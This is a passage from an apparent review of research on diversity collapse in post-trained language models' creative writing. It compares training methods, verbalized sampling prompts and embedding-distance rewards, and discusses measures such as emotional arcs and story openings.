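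Human raters also preferred this model to two alternatives trained on the same prompts. One used the method from *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), which takes into account how much each training story differs from others for the same prompt. The other used the method from *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), which rewards differences in meaning. On a five-point scale, raters gave the new model 3.87 for diversity, and the others 2.95 and 2.82. They did not rate the original Llama model, so these scores don't show how much more varied people would find the stories after training. The model trained with Chung and colleagues' method is also a weak comparison, because it finished only 1.7% of its stories.

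### Verbalized sampling

Users who can't retrain a model can change the prompt. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling alongside their theory of typicality bias. In this method, the user asks for several answers and a probability for each, for example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". In a variant, the user asks only for answers with a probability below 0.10.

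In creative writing, this raised diversity to 1.6–2.1 times the level of ordinary prompting, with the same total number of answers. Zhang and colleagues report that it recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity and improved human ratings by 25.7%. Larger models gained more.

These gains are compatible with evidence that post-training builds the narrowing into the weights, because the weights define a separate distribution of outputs for every prompt. A model may give the same joke nearly every time it is asked for one, and nearly the same list every time it is asked for five, but that list still contains five different jokes. Post-training has made the rarer jokes unlikely as single replies without removing the model's ability to write them. Karouzos and colleagues' test without a reasoning trace asked for one answer at a time, so it could not have detected that ability.

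When Springer and colleagues asked instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models for several varied stories in one conversation, diversity rose but stayed below that of the base models. A user who always takes the first answer in a list may gain little. A program has to sample from the list to get variety across users.

The benefit of asking for probabilities is less clear. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with simply asking for all the answers, using questions that have many. At 100 answers, adding a request for probabilities to the user's prompt lowered GPT-4o's coverage from 92.8% to 87.2% but raised Llama 8B's from 92.4% to 93.8%. The original version of verbalized sampling, which puts its instructions in the system prompt, where developers place standing instructions, reached only 77.6% with GPT-4o and 89.3% with Llama 8B.

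Zhang and colleagues' theory predicts that a model asked for a plain list will spread its answers evenly over the possibilities, while one asked for a list with probabilities will approximate the answers' frequencies in pretraining. An even spread gives better coverage, but probabilities are useful when the proportions matter, as in simulating how a population would answer a survey. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities, the average over ten trials was close to the states' frequencies in a pretraining corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

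### Emotional arcs and openings

All these methods depend on someone's choice of what counts as different. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, examines two features of stories that the usual measures ignore, how emotion changes over the story and what type of opening it has. Both became less varied even when training used techniques meant to preserve diversity. The paper tentatively attributes this to training that exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the reward. Its abstract gives no figures and names no methods, so the finding is a reason for caution about the whole group, not evidence against any one method.

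The odds formula from the first section shows how this could happen. Suppose a story has a genre g and an arc a, and its reward is quality(a) + variety(g). The optimum is

p∗(g, a) ∝ p₀(g, a) exp( quality(a)/β ) exp( variety(g)/β )

The variety term cancels between two stories in the same genre. If the reward model scores hopeful endings slightly higher, training raises their odds by the same factor as it would without the variety term. The model can then write in nine genres and still give nearly every story the same kind of ending. DARLING's multiplication changes the size of this effect but doesn't remove it.

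None of the tests above rules this out. DivPO's word counts can't detect an arc. DARLING's classifier may well treat two stories with different characters as different even if the same feelings follow in the same order. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos label a story's overall tone, not how it changes. The main story test for annotation-anchored training begins every story with "Once upon a time", so it can't measure variety in openings. Verbalized sampling doesn't define variety in advance, but the five stories on a list could still share an arc. A developer could add arcs and openings to the reward, but stories could still lack variety in any feature the reward leaves out.

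Methods that optimise embedding distance are especially easy to game because they reduce every difference between two texts to one number. Training can raise that number by changing only the easiest features, such as names and settings. Average distance can even reward repetition, because it doesn't measure how many different ideas a set contains. Five copies each of two stories with a similarity of 0.2 have an average pairwise distance of 0.44, while ten different stories with a pairwise similarity of 0.7 average only 0.30.

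Solati Dehkordi and Lampos tested such a reward by replacing their variety score with embedding distance. Training started from the same fiction-trained model and raised the distance from 0.174 to 0.230, slightly above the 0.226 reached with their own reward. Genre coverage improved a little, but coverage of tones fell from 72% to 62% and of styles from 68% to 54%, about the same as in the original Llama model.

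Chen and colleagues' method avoids rewarding duplicates by using determinantal point processes. These score a set of answers by the determinant of its similarity matrix, which is zero if any two answers have the same embedding. A set that repeats two stories therefore can't outscore a set of ten different ones, but the method also can't reward a difference in emotional arc that the embedding doesn't capture. For this reason, embedding distance is safer as one of several checks during training than as the reward. At least one of the other checks should cover a feature that the reward leaves out.
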